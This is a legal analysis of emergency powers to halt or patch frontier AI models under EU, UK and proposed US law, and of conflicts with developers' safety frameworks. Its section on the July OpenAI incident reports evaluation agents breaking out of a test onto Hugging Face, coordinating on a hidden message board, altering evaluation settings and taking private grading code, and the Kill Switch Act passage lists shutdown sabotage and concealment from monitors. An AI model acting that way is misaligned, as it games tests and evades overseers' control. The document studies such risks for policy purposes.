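The AI Office has the powers of a product-safety inspector over the systems it supervises. These powers come from the general law on market surveillance, Regulation 2019/1020, as consolidated by the European Union (2024). The Office can order a company to make sure that a product "no longer presents a risk", to keep it off the market, to withdraw or recall it immediately, or to render it inoperable. The first of these orders would cover a patch, and it is the clearest authority to order a repair among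 the powers compared here.

Officials must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they make a decision. If the matter is too urgent to wait, they can decide first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. They must also state the exact grounds for the order and tell the company how to challenge it. The AI Office must notify the national authority responsible for the market before restricting or recalling a system, but does not need its consent. Anthropic had none of these procedural rights in June 2026.

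If a company does not carry out a corrective action, the AI Office can impose a periodic penalty for each day of delay. The Omnibus caps each day's penalty at 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year. The wording is ambiguous but most naturally means 5 per cent of an average day's turnover, which is about €1.4 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion. If the 5 per cent applied to the whole year's turnover, the daily maximum for the same company would be €500 million, which a court would probably find disproportionate.

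The AI Office can also fine the company for disobeying and recover the cost of its investigation. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine or daily penalty. The daily penalties apply to systems, so a developer that refuses to withdraw the underlying model faces only the ordinary fine from the Commission.

The division matters in an emergency because most developers sell the same model both through their own chatbot and as a service that other companies build into their products. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office could order a developer to repair its chatbot. To stop other companies' products from using the faulty model, the Commission would need Article 93 or interim measures, which have different conditions.

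### The United Kingdom

Britain has no emergency power aimed at AI developers. The AI Security Institute has no statutory power to order a company to do anything.

The broadest general power is Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, damage to property and disruption to supplies of money or energy, communications or health services. A severe AI-enabled cyberattack could qualify, and the government can act before the attack happens if it is imminent.

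The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do, including giving a minister power to issue directions to a company. On paper, the minister could use that power to order either a shutdown or a patch. The regulations could also suspend a legal duty that conflicted with the direction, or protect a company that obeyed it, although the Act does not require either.

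Ministers can make regulations under Part 2 only if the need is urgent, existing law is inadequate or too slow, and the regulations are proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Courts can strike them down, including on human-rights grounds. They can create only minor offences, punishable by at most three months in prison or a fine. Ministers did not use Part 2 even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they relied mainly on public health law, and they would probably hesitate to use it against a single company's software.

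The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers a less drastic power, but only if someone is buying or gaining control of a company or asset. The government can block the deal or attach conditions to it, and can issue an interim order while it investigates. The Act covers assets such as software and technical information, so it could apply to a sale of model weights. It would not help with a fault in a model that its developer already owns and operates.

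Another possible route is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets a minister give a telecommunications operator in Britain a national security notice requiring it to take specified steps. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice. The Act defines an operator broadly, but Parliament had communications companies in mind, and it is uncertain whether the definition covers a chatbot provider.

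Geography also limits all these powers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a minister could direct it directly. A company that runs its models on American servers would be harder to compel. The government could give orders to the company's British staff, or tell British networks to block the service, but it could not easily make engineers in San Francisco release a patch.

### Which powers can force a patch?

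The table compares the powers most likely to apply to a frontier developer. "Protection" means a rule that limits the company's liability to others, or to the enforcing authority, for obeying.

| Power | Can it force a positive act, such as a patch? | Can it force a halt? | Protection for those who obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Not directly; officials can make a patch a condition of a licence | Yes, for foreign persons | None in the provisions cited in June 2026 |
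| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Doubtful | Yes, where there is a foreign interest | Yes, for good-faith reliance on an order |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Yes, through a priority contract, within limits | Doubtful | Yes, a liability clause with no expiry date |
| Federal Trade Commission | Possibly, through a court or a settlement | Yes, quickly only through a court | None specific to obeying an order |
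| EU AI Act, Article 93 (models) | Yes, after an evaluation | Yes | None against private claims; binding commitments can end the Commission's own case |
| EU interim measures (models) | Perhaps | Yes, on an apparent infringement | None |
| EU Digital Omnibus (systems) | Yes | Yes | None against private claims; binding commitments can end the AI Office's own case |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Yes, if the regulations provide for it | Yes, if the regulations provide for it | None automatic; the regulations could add it |
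| UK National Security and Investment Act | Only as a condition connected with an acquisition | Only in connection with an acquisition | No immunity; the government may give financial help after a final order |

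## What new emergency powers have been proposed, and how would they work?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would each give US officials a power designed to stop a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before anyone was harmed, but the developer could not ask a court to weigh the evidence until the Secretary issued a final order, which might never happen. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the developer go to court immediately, but the Secretary of Homeland Security could not act until an incident occurred, and the bill has no provision for ending the order.

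### What the Commerce Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act rests on the idea of an imminent catastrophic risk, which the US House of Representatives' text defines by cause as well as by scale. Harm above the bill's thresholds for deaths, injuries or property damage counts only if it comes from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- helps someone to develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources do not;
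- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material. The bill does not specify how soon or how likely the harm must be to count as imminent.

Anthropic's main defence in June was that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Under the bill, it would not have helped that GPT-5.5 gave the same answers, because the bill excludes risks from already public information only if the public can get it from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic's point that the flaws were already known might have helped. Officials would then have had to show that a wider breach of the safeguards was impending and could cause harm on the required scale.

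Another exclusion covers the federal government's lawful activity, so the Secretary could not suspend a model because of risks from the military's lawful use of it.

The power would apply to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That includes companies too small to be covered by the bill's duty to publish and follow a safety policy, so some developers could receive an order when they have no binding policy that it could conflict with.

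To alert the Secretary early enough to act, every frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside auditor. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would not have to act on the referral.

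Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, credited the bill's sponsors with including a mechanism to halt deployment of a dangerous model, but objected that developers would still decide whether to release it in the first place. The Alliance for a Better Future was more positive, praising the bill's "meaningful emergency response authority" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Both groups are probably right, because Section 8 would let officials interrupt a release, but developers would not need anyone's permission to begin one.

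### The first 45 days

Every emergency order would begin as a provisional order, because the Secretary could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in force. To issue a provisional order, the Secretary would need only a preliminary determination that the danger exists. The full written finding and any technical assessment could come later. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

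Before issuing an order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to be heard and to fix the problem so that the order becomes unnecessary. The bill sets no minimum period for this, so an hour might be enough. A Secretary who skips this step because the danger is too close must serve a written explanation with the order and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

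The order must state its preliminary basis and the criteria for ending it. It must also describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, although the Secretary may issue an order even when no such action exists. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic apparently contained none of these elements.

A developer that wants to contest the order has ten days to request an expedited hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill has no express exception for classified material, though officials would probably want one. The main weakness is that the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges it.

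The calendar below assumes that the developer waits until the last day to request a hearing and that the Secretary takes all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Officials serve the provisional order, which binds the developer at once |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision; a final order could follow the same day, and the developer could then sue |
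| 45 | The provisional order lapses if the Secretary has not issued a final order |
| 130 | A final order issued on day 40 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
| 220 | A first renewal of the full 90 days runs out |

The provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing, whichever comes first, so a developer can shorten it by requesting the hearing sooner. If the developer asks on day 0, the decision is due by day 30, and the order must end or be replaced by a final one by day 37. If the developer waits until day 10, the decision may not come until day 40. Seven more days would run to day 47, so the 45-day limit would apply first.

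The bill sets no penalty for a Secretary who misses the 30-day deadline. But once a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order without first deciding the hearing. The provisional order expires after day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue another against substantially the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed, so officials could not keep a model offline with repeated provisional orders based on the same evidence.

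### Final orders, renewal and rescission

For a final order, the Secretary must issue a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them to the model and attach the results. If the Secretary has published no methods, no technical assessment is required, which creates an incentive not to publish any.

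A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. A model could stay suspended for years, but officials would have to justify the suspension again about four times a year.

The Secretary must rescind an order, wholly or partly, once the developer meets the order's criteria or the danger has passed. The developer can apply for rescission, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. After refusing once, the Secretary may reject a further application without much consideration unless it is based substantially on something new.

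Besides the daily fines, anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs or induces someone else to do so, could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General could also get an injunction by showing that someone had violated the order or was about to, without the usual requirement to prove that the violation would cause irreparable harm. An executive who believed an order was mistaken and kept the model running while lawyers contested it would be taking a personal risk.

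### When could a court examine the order?

Until a final order is issued, a court could review, suspend or limit a provisional order only on a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could argue that closing a product without a prior hearing denies due process, but not that officials had misread a test result. It is unclear whether a developer could argue that a particular order violated its right to free speech, because the permitted claims are challenges to the statute and the Secretary's authority.

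Once the Secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge may set the order aside if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge reviews whether the Secretary considered the evidence and reasoned sensibly from it, and must uphold a reasonable order even if the judge would have decided differently.

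A developer that requests a hearing may have to wait until day 40 to sue. If it doesn't request one, the Secretary may issue a final order as soon as the ten-day period ends, and the developer can sue then. But it would give up the only early proceeding in which the Secretary has to prove the case. It also cannot force the Secretary to issue a final order, so it might skip the hearing and still be unable to sue.

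If the Secretary keeps a model offline for 45 days and then lets the provisional order lapse, there is never a final order, so on the plain words of the bill no court can decide whether the provisional order was justified. The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models would have fitted within that period. The public might not see the order either, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but only Congress is sure to get a copy of a provisional order.

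This could cause trouble for a developer that obeyed. A customer might sue over the 45 lost days, and the developer would answer that the law required it to cut off service. The customer might reply that the order was unlawful or did not require so much. The judge might treat the order as valid because the bill forbids any court to review it, which would help the developer. Or the judge might decide that hearing a contract dispute is not a "review" of the order and examine the order's legality anyway. If Congress protected developers only for obeying *lawful* orders, the developer could not sue to establish that the order was lawful.

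The bill expressly stops a developer from contesting the validity of a final order when the government sues to enforce it. It has no such rule for provisional orders, though the general bar on review seems to have the same effect. A judge might well hesitate to impose penalties of $10 million a day for violating an order that no court had been allowed to review.

One can reasonably argue for keeping courts out at the start, because a judge asked to suspend an order on the first day would have little evidence and no time, and a mistaken suspension could let the catastrophe happen. This argument is strong for the first few days but much weaker by day 40. It is no reason to bar a court from ruling after the order has lapsed, when a ruling could no longer endanger anyone.

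### How a restriction could force a repair

The Secretary could not order a developer to write and release a patch, but could get much the same result by restricting a model while it lacks certain safeguards. For example, an order might forbid public access to a model unless it runs with a classifier that blocks requests for attack code. The developer could comply by keeping the model offline, or it could add the classifier and restore access.

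Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, a suspension order also covers any version of the model that the developer makes by altering its weights, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. That includes a version altered to repair the model. The order also covers later models that the developer trains substantially on the suspended model's outputs. These rules stop a company from changing a model slightly and selling it again under a new name.

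The form of the order therefore matters a great deal for the 24-hour patch. Under a complete suspension, the developer would have to ask the Secretary to rescind the order before releasing the repaired model, and the Secretary could take 14 days to answer. The developer could finish its two-week test in that time and keep its promise. If the order instead restricts only models that lack a particular safeguard, the developer may release the repaired model as soon as it has that safeguard. Customers and officials would then press the company to skip the test, although it could still legally stay offline and finish.

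The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published, because people unconnected to the developer who had downloaded the weights could keep running them, whether or not they had been patched.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to require companies, within 90 days, to be able to stop an AI system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down entirely. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. According to the US House text, the requirement would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems that took more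 than $100 million of computing power to develop.

The Secretary must also consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. A developer that had built such controls would have more choices than Anthropic had in June. But the bill might not have solved Anthropic's problem, because a company can suspend a suspicious account without knowing its owner's nationality.

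The emergency power depends on a covered incident. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

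The bill requires harm only in cases of unintended conduct, so a system that hid its activity from a monitor could justify an order before it had injured anyone. The definition of loss of control is particularly wide. Read literally, it might include an AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files while pursuing a goal its makers never intended. The main limit in such a minor case is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

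Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident has occurred. The developer has no right to prior notice, and the order does not have to include reasons. The Secretary must report the determination to Congress but has no express duty to explain it to the developer.

After receiving an order, the developer must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, confirm that it has complied and, as far as practicable, tell users how the order affects them. Officials must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. The FRONTIER Act has no such check for its emergency orders. The notice to users could also help the developer later, as a record made at the time that it acted under an order.

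The developer has 48 hours to request reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary does not answer, the request counts as refused, so the developer should know the outcome by day 7. The developer also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, known as the D.C. Circuit, and the bill does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. The bill does not stop the court from suspending the order while it considers the case.

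The bill is much less clear about how an order would end. It sets no expiry date, no criteria for lifting an order and no procedure for a developer that repairs its model on, say, day 30. By then the 48 hours would have passed. The developer could still petition the D.C. Circuit until day 60, but judges would ordinarily ask whether the order was justified when the Secretary made it. The developer could argue that an order is no longer proportionate once the danger has passed. That seems a sensible reading of "proportionate", though a company would much prefer an explicit clause.

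### How the two bills differ

| Question | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials act before harm? | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is present or impending | Only after a covered incident, though most kinds need no harm |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, expressly | Probably, but only at a company that also supplies AI to others |
| Can it stop training? | Yes | Doubtful |
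| How long can an order last? | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No stated limit |
| When can a court weigh the evidence? | After a final order | At once |
| Must officials verify compliance? | No such duty | Yes |
| Is it the only federal power for its purpose? | Yes | No |

The difference over internal use matters because developers usually run their most capable models privately before releasing them. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that supply the technology to third parties and earn substantial revenue from it, so it would not apply to a laboratory that trained very powerful models but sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act would cover that laboratory as soon as its training passed the computing threshold.

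The AI Kill Switch Act lists only actions that apply to a system already running. The Secretary's power to order "proportionate" action is not limited to that list, so an official could try to use it to halt a training run, but a court might consider that too broad a reading of the Act.

The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is the bill's most direct response to the events of June. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, describes section 8 as the exclusive means for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause explicitly includes the President. If officials used another power for that reason, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue immediately.

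But whether the clause applies depends on the reason for the action. One of the provisions that Lutnick cited in June concerned diversion to foreign military intelligence. The Commerce Department could say that such a letter was based on that risk and had nothing to do with an imminent catastrophe. The developer would then have to prove that the catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason, which is hard when the letter gives no reasons.

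The clause would also cause a problem if Congress passed both bills unchanged. Other statutes can authorise action based on fear of a catastrophe only if they expressly refer to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not. An order to shut down a model after a loss of control might therefore be unenforceable if officials had issued it largely because of that fear. Adding a one-sentence reference to section 8 to the Act would fix this.

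### Would the July OpenAI incident have triggered either power?

Both bills reached the House in the same week as news of a real emergency, in which agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an advanced AI system had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment".

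After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

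The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover this incident, because it applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the incident began inside a test. Otherwise, the incident appears to fit the Act's description of loss of control. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not intended, and some altered settings without permission. The secret message board might also count as concealment from monitoring.

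OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers everything the agents did during the evaluation. The Secretary could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company's computers does not. That seems the better reading for red-teaming. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment, so OpenAI would still have a serious argument. The Secretary's case is weakest for an order about the commands on OpenAI's own computers, which stayed within the company.

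The exclusion is useful because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests so that they can correct it, and they would test less if provoking it could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep this benefit by excluding only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no general exclusion for testing and covers internal use. Its listed causes include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The $1 billion damage threshold would be the obstacle. Nothing reported about the break-in suggests damage near that amount, so the Secretary would have to show a foreseeable and material risk that the same agents, or the same model in further use, would cause it. Access to a platform used by so many AI developers makes that conceivable. If OpenAI had already stopped the evaluation, however, it could argue that the risk was no longer impending.

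The Secretary could have justified a provisional order more easily than a final one, because it would have required only a preliminary determination while the facts were still coming in. The incident would very probably have had to be reported within 72 hours, since the reporting duty covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whatever the damage. Trahan said in a release reproduced by Capitol Releases that Congress must act "before the next major incident".

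### British proposals

In Britain, one proposed amendment would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks, put forward its own proposals in September 2025.

Unlike a power over developers, a power over data centres would not depend on the developer's cooperation, and it could be quick. But one building may run a frontier model alongside the records of a hospital or a bank, so a shutdown could harm people who have nothing to do with AI. It also would not patch the model or stop the developer from running it in another country. The data centre's operator, rather than the developer, would need legal protection, because it would be breaking its contracts on a minister's instructions.

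### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. Neither it nor the AI Kill Switch Act has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 expires, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce both again.

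Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the next version of the FRONTIER Act may be rather different. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

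An emergency power also has support outside Congress. Lau and colleagues note that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and for rules on AI liability.

Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November and promised that the full text would follow, according to the news release carried by Targeted News Service. The text had still not been published ten days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports one major change to the bill's treatment of pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including disclosure about catastrophic risks. The revised bill would leave in force state laws that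 are more protective than the federal one. A developer obeying a federal order might then have to answer to more state authorities about its safety policy.

Neither bill, as introduced in July, protects a developer that obeys an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act requires officials to consider a company's good-faith efforts, but only when setting a penalty for violating that Act. Published accounts of the November summary mention no new protection, but Trahan has not released the bill's text, so it is unclear whether she has added one.

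## When would obeying an order break a safety policy, and what would follow?

An order to shut a model down would rarely break a developer's safety policy. Conflicts are more likely when an official orders a company to release something quickly, keep something secret or hand over a model's weights. California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and its Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's version of this duty begins on 1 January 2027 and Illinois's a year later. None of the three laws has a specific exception for a company that breaks its policy because an official ordered it to.

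### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its review of safeguards before a release and its response to safety incidents, but the legislature left most of the content to the company. The law doesn't require a two-week test, for example, but a company that promises one in its framework must carry it out.

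New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each matter. A more detailed framework probably contains more promises that a developer could break by obeying an order.

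Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it does not require developers to publish a framework and comply with it until 2028.

Section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act would create the same duty in federal law. All four texts apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

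| Law | When the duty to comply begins | Size of company | Maximum penalty for breaking the policy | Who can sue for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than $500 million of revenue in the previous year | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State Attorney General |
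| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2028 | Same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | One year after enactment, or later for newly large companies | More than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | $1 million per violation, with each day a new violation | US Attorney General, and state Attorneys General who opt in |

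The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have no such delay, so for about a year after the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce could issue orders to developers whom only state law required to follow their safety policies.

A company that keeps a separate framework for SB 53, as Anthropic does, would argue that California could not penalise it for skipping a two-week test promised only in its voluntary policy. The Attorney General might reply that SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which would include the voluntary policy whatever the company calls it. The company probably has the better argument, since the Act requires one framework and the company has identified which document that is. But SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that rule covers the voluntary policy too.

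### Does good faith excuse a breach?

All four texts contain a good-faith exception, but it covers only a company's statements. Under the state laws, a developer that wrongly announces it has finished its tests is not liable for the statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but a developer that skips the tests in good faith because an official gave it 24 hours to comply has no such defence. The FRONTIER Act's exception is even narrower, applying only to statements in the reports developers publish when they release a model.

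A California State Assembly analysis lists the good-faith exemption among the amendments to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators probably weren't thinking about emergency orders, but a court could infer from the amendment that they chose not to extend the exemption to the duty to comply.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal body. A developer whose Pentagon contract required an early release could rely on the contract exception, but a developer obeying an emergency order could not, because an order is not a contract. California would therefore give more protection to a company that had agreed to depart from its policy for money than to one that had no choice. New York and Illinois have no exception for federal contracts.

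New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or safety incident. A developer could use this to blame the official who ordered the release. That might help if someone sued over the harm, but the state can penalise a breach of the framework even if nobody was hurt.

A company that obeyed an order can more realistically hope for a small penalty. All three states tie the amount to the severity of the violation, and a judge would presumably be lenient about a breach that an official had demanded. The Attorney General might also decide not to sue.

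Under the FRONTIER Act, more people could decide whether to sue over a broken policy, including any state Attorney General who had opted in to receive developers' incident reports. The US Attorney General could block a state's suit by suing over the same violation, but it would be odd for the Justice Department to sue a company for obeying the Commerce Secretary. If the Justice Department didn't sue, the state's case could go ahead.

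A state could also ask a judge to order the developer to follow its policy. The request would probably fail while an emergency order was in force, because the US House of Representatives bill gives the federal district court in Washington exclusive jurisdiction over any court order that affects the enforcement of an emergency order. No similar rule would stop another court from imposing a penalty for breaking the policy.

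The breach would be hard to hide because the FRONTIER Act, and Illinois from 2028, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations from the safety policy, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and send one to the authorities. An auditor's note that the company was acting under an order would support a plea for leniency, but neither text makes obeying an order a defence.

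### Which orders would conflict with a policy?

A company that switches its model off can usually keep its safety promises, as Anthropic apparently did in June. But a FRONTIER Act order could suspend internal use as well as public access, which would stop the company's own testers from using the model. If its safety policy promised new tests every six months, the company might miss a round. The Secretary could avoid this by exempting safety testing, since the bill allows an order to cover only particular people or purposes.

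The 24-hour patch creates a conflict over speed. A promise of outside review could create the same conflict, since reviewers may need weeks. The company may also have to publish a report on its risk assessments by the time it releases the patch, because all four texts require one for a new or substantially modified model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a modification is substantial only if it significantly changes how the company deploys the model, such as by adding a feature, and calls for a new risk assessment. A patch that only closes a gap in the safeguards probably doesn't qualify. The state laws leave developers to explain in their frameworks what they count as a substantial modification. If a report is due, the company can meet the disclosure rule by admitting in the report that it has assessed very little, but this would also document its broken promise.

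Some orders would conflict with the substance of a policy, however much time the developer had. An official might require a developer to keep serving a model, or offer it to more users, after tests had shown a dangerous ability for which the developer had no adequate safeguard. The FRONTIER Act could not support such an order because it only allows the Secretary to suspend or restrict, but a priority contract under the Defense Production Act might support one. The developer could then point out that the definition of catastrophic risk in all four texts excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a framework need not cover them. That would be a weak answer if the developer's own framework had no such exclusion.

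Legislators have partly dealt with orders that require secrecy. If an order forbids the developer to publish something it has promised to disclose, all four texts let the developer redact the published document to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. Under the state laws, the description and justification needn't reveal details that would defeat the redaction's purpose.

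These redaction rules don't cover confidential incident reports to state officials. California allows 15 days for such a report, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Suppose a loss of control over a model injures someone, and a federal official orders the developer to tell nobody outside the federal government. The developer would have to disobey either the official or the state. California can reduce this conflict by accepting a report made under an equivalent federal law in place of its own, without requiring a copy. New York can also accept federal reports, but the developer must send the state a copy at the same time.

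An order can also conflict with a company's promises about its model's weights. The state laws require a framework to describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. A company might promise that the weights will never leave its most secure servers, and then be ordered to give a government laboratory a copy. A lawful order presumably makes the transfer authorised, so the company would not be admitting a security failure, but it would still have broken its promise. A company might instead have promised to destroy the weights of a model it cannot make safe, but the AI Kill Switch Act would require it to preserve them after an emergency order. The company would then have to keep guarding the weights of a dangerous model.

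### What do developers' own policies allow?

The answer depends largely on the policy's wording, because the laws enforce whatever the company has written. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, eight days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls. It has an appendix on commitments related to competitors but no section or appendix devoted to government orders, so Anthropic would have to rely on the policy's general allowance for reported deviations.

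OpenAI allows lighter evaluations for updated models. This allowance might cover many patches, but it would not cover a patch that an order required before even the lighter evaluation was complete.

A developer could prevent most of these conflicts by adding one clause to its framework. The clause might say that if a public authority lawfully orders a fix sooner than the company's tests allow, the company will release the fix, limit access as far as the order permits and finish the tests afterwards. A company that did this would be following its framework, so there would be no breach to penalise. SB 53 appears to allow such a clause, since it requires a section on incident response and leaves the content to the company. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements under the FRONTIER Act might restrict it.

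The clause would make the promise less valuable to customers, who would learn that an official could override it. If the clause covered requests as well as binding orders, the company could drop its tests after a phone call like those Anthropic received on 12 June.

### Could the developer amend its policy first?

A developer without such a clause could try to add one after the order arrived. None of the four texts requires a developer to give advance notice of an amendment or get a regulator's approval for it. If officials served the order at nine in the morning, the board could approve an exception by evening and the company could release the patch before the next day's deadline. The company would have 30 days from the amendment to publish a justification for any material change to the framework.

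The state laws allow the same 30 days for publishing the amended framework itself. During that time, the published policy could be one the company no longer followed. An Attorney General might argue that the company must comply with the published version until the new one is posted. The company would answer that a 30-day period makes sense only if an amendment can take effect before publication. The company could avoid the dispute by posting the new text before releasing the patch.

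Amending the framework therefore seems to protect a company from a penalty for breaking it, provided the company amends it before releasing anything. An amendment could not excuse an earlier breach. A judge might also be suspicious of an exception that applied to one model for one day, because the duty to comply means little if a company can suspend it whenever it is inconvenient. A government order would at least be a better reason for the exception than convenience.

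The amended framework would still have to meet the law's requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, these would include the Under Secretary's minimum standards. If one of those standards required testing before every modified release, the board could not remove that requirement by amending the framework. For the very largest developers, a licensed auditor would also have to tell the government within seven days if new information led it to conclude that the company no longer controlled its risks acceptably.

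### Could customers or investors call the old promise deceptive?

An amendment changes only what the company must do from then on. Customers may already have bought the service, or investors bought shares, because the company said it tested every modified model for two weeks. The three state laws leave other legal remedies in place, so the company could still face claims under consumer-protection, contract or securities law.

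New York and Illinois state that their AI laws create no private right to sue. A customer there would need another basis for a lawsuit, such as the state's general law against deceptive business practices. California's SB 53 has no such statement, though it lets only the Attorney General recover the penalty. California's unfair-competition law lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that another statute makes unlawful, so a customer could try to sue under it for a breach of SB 53. A customer who won would normally recover money paid to the company, but not damages for lost records.

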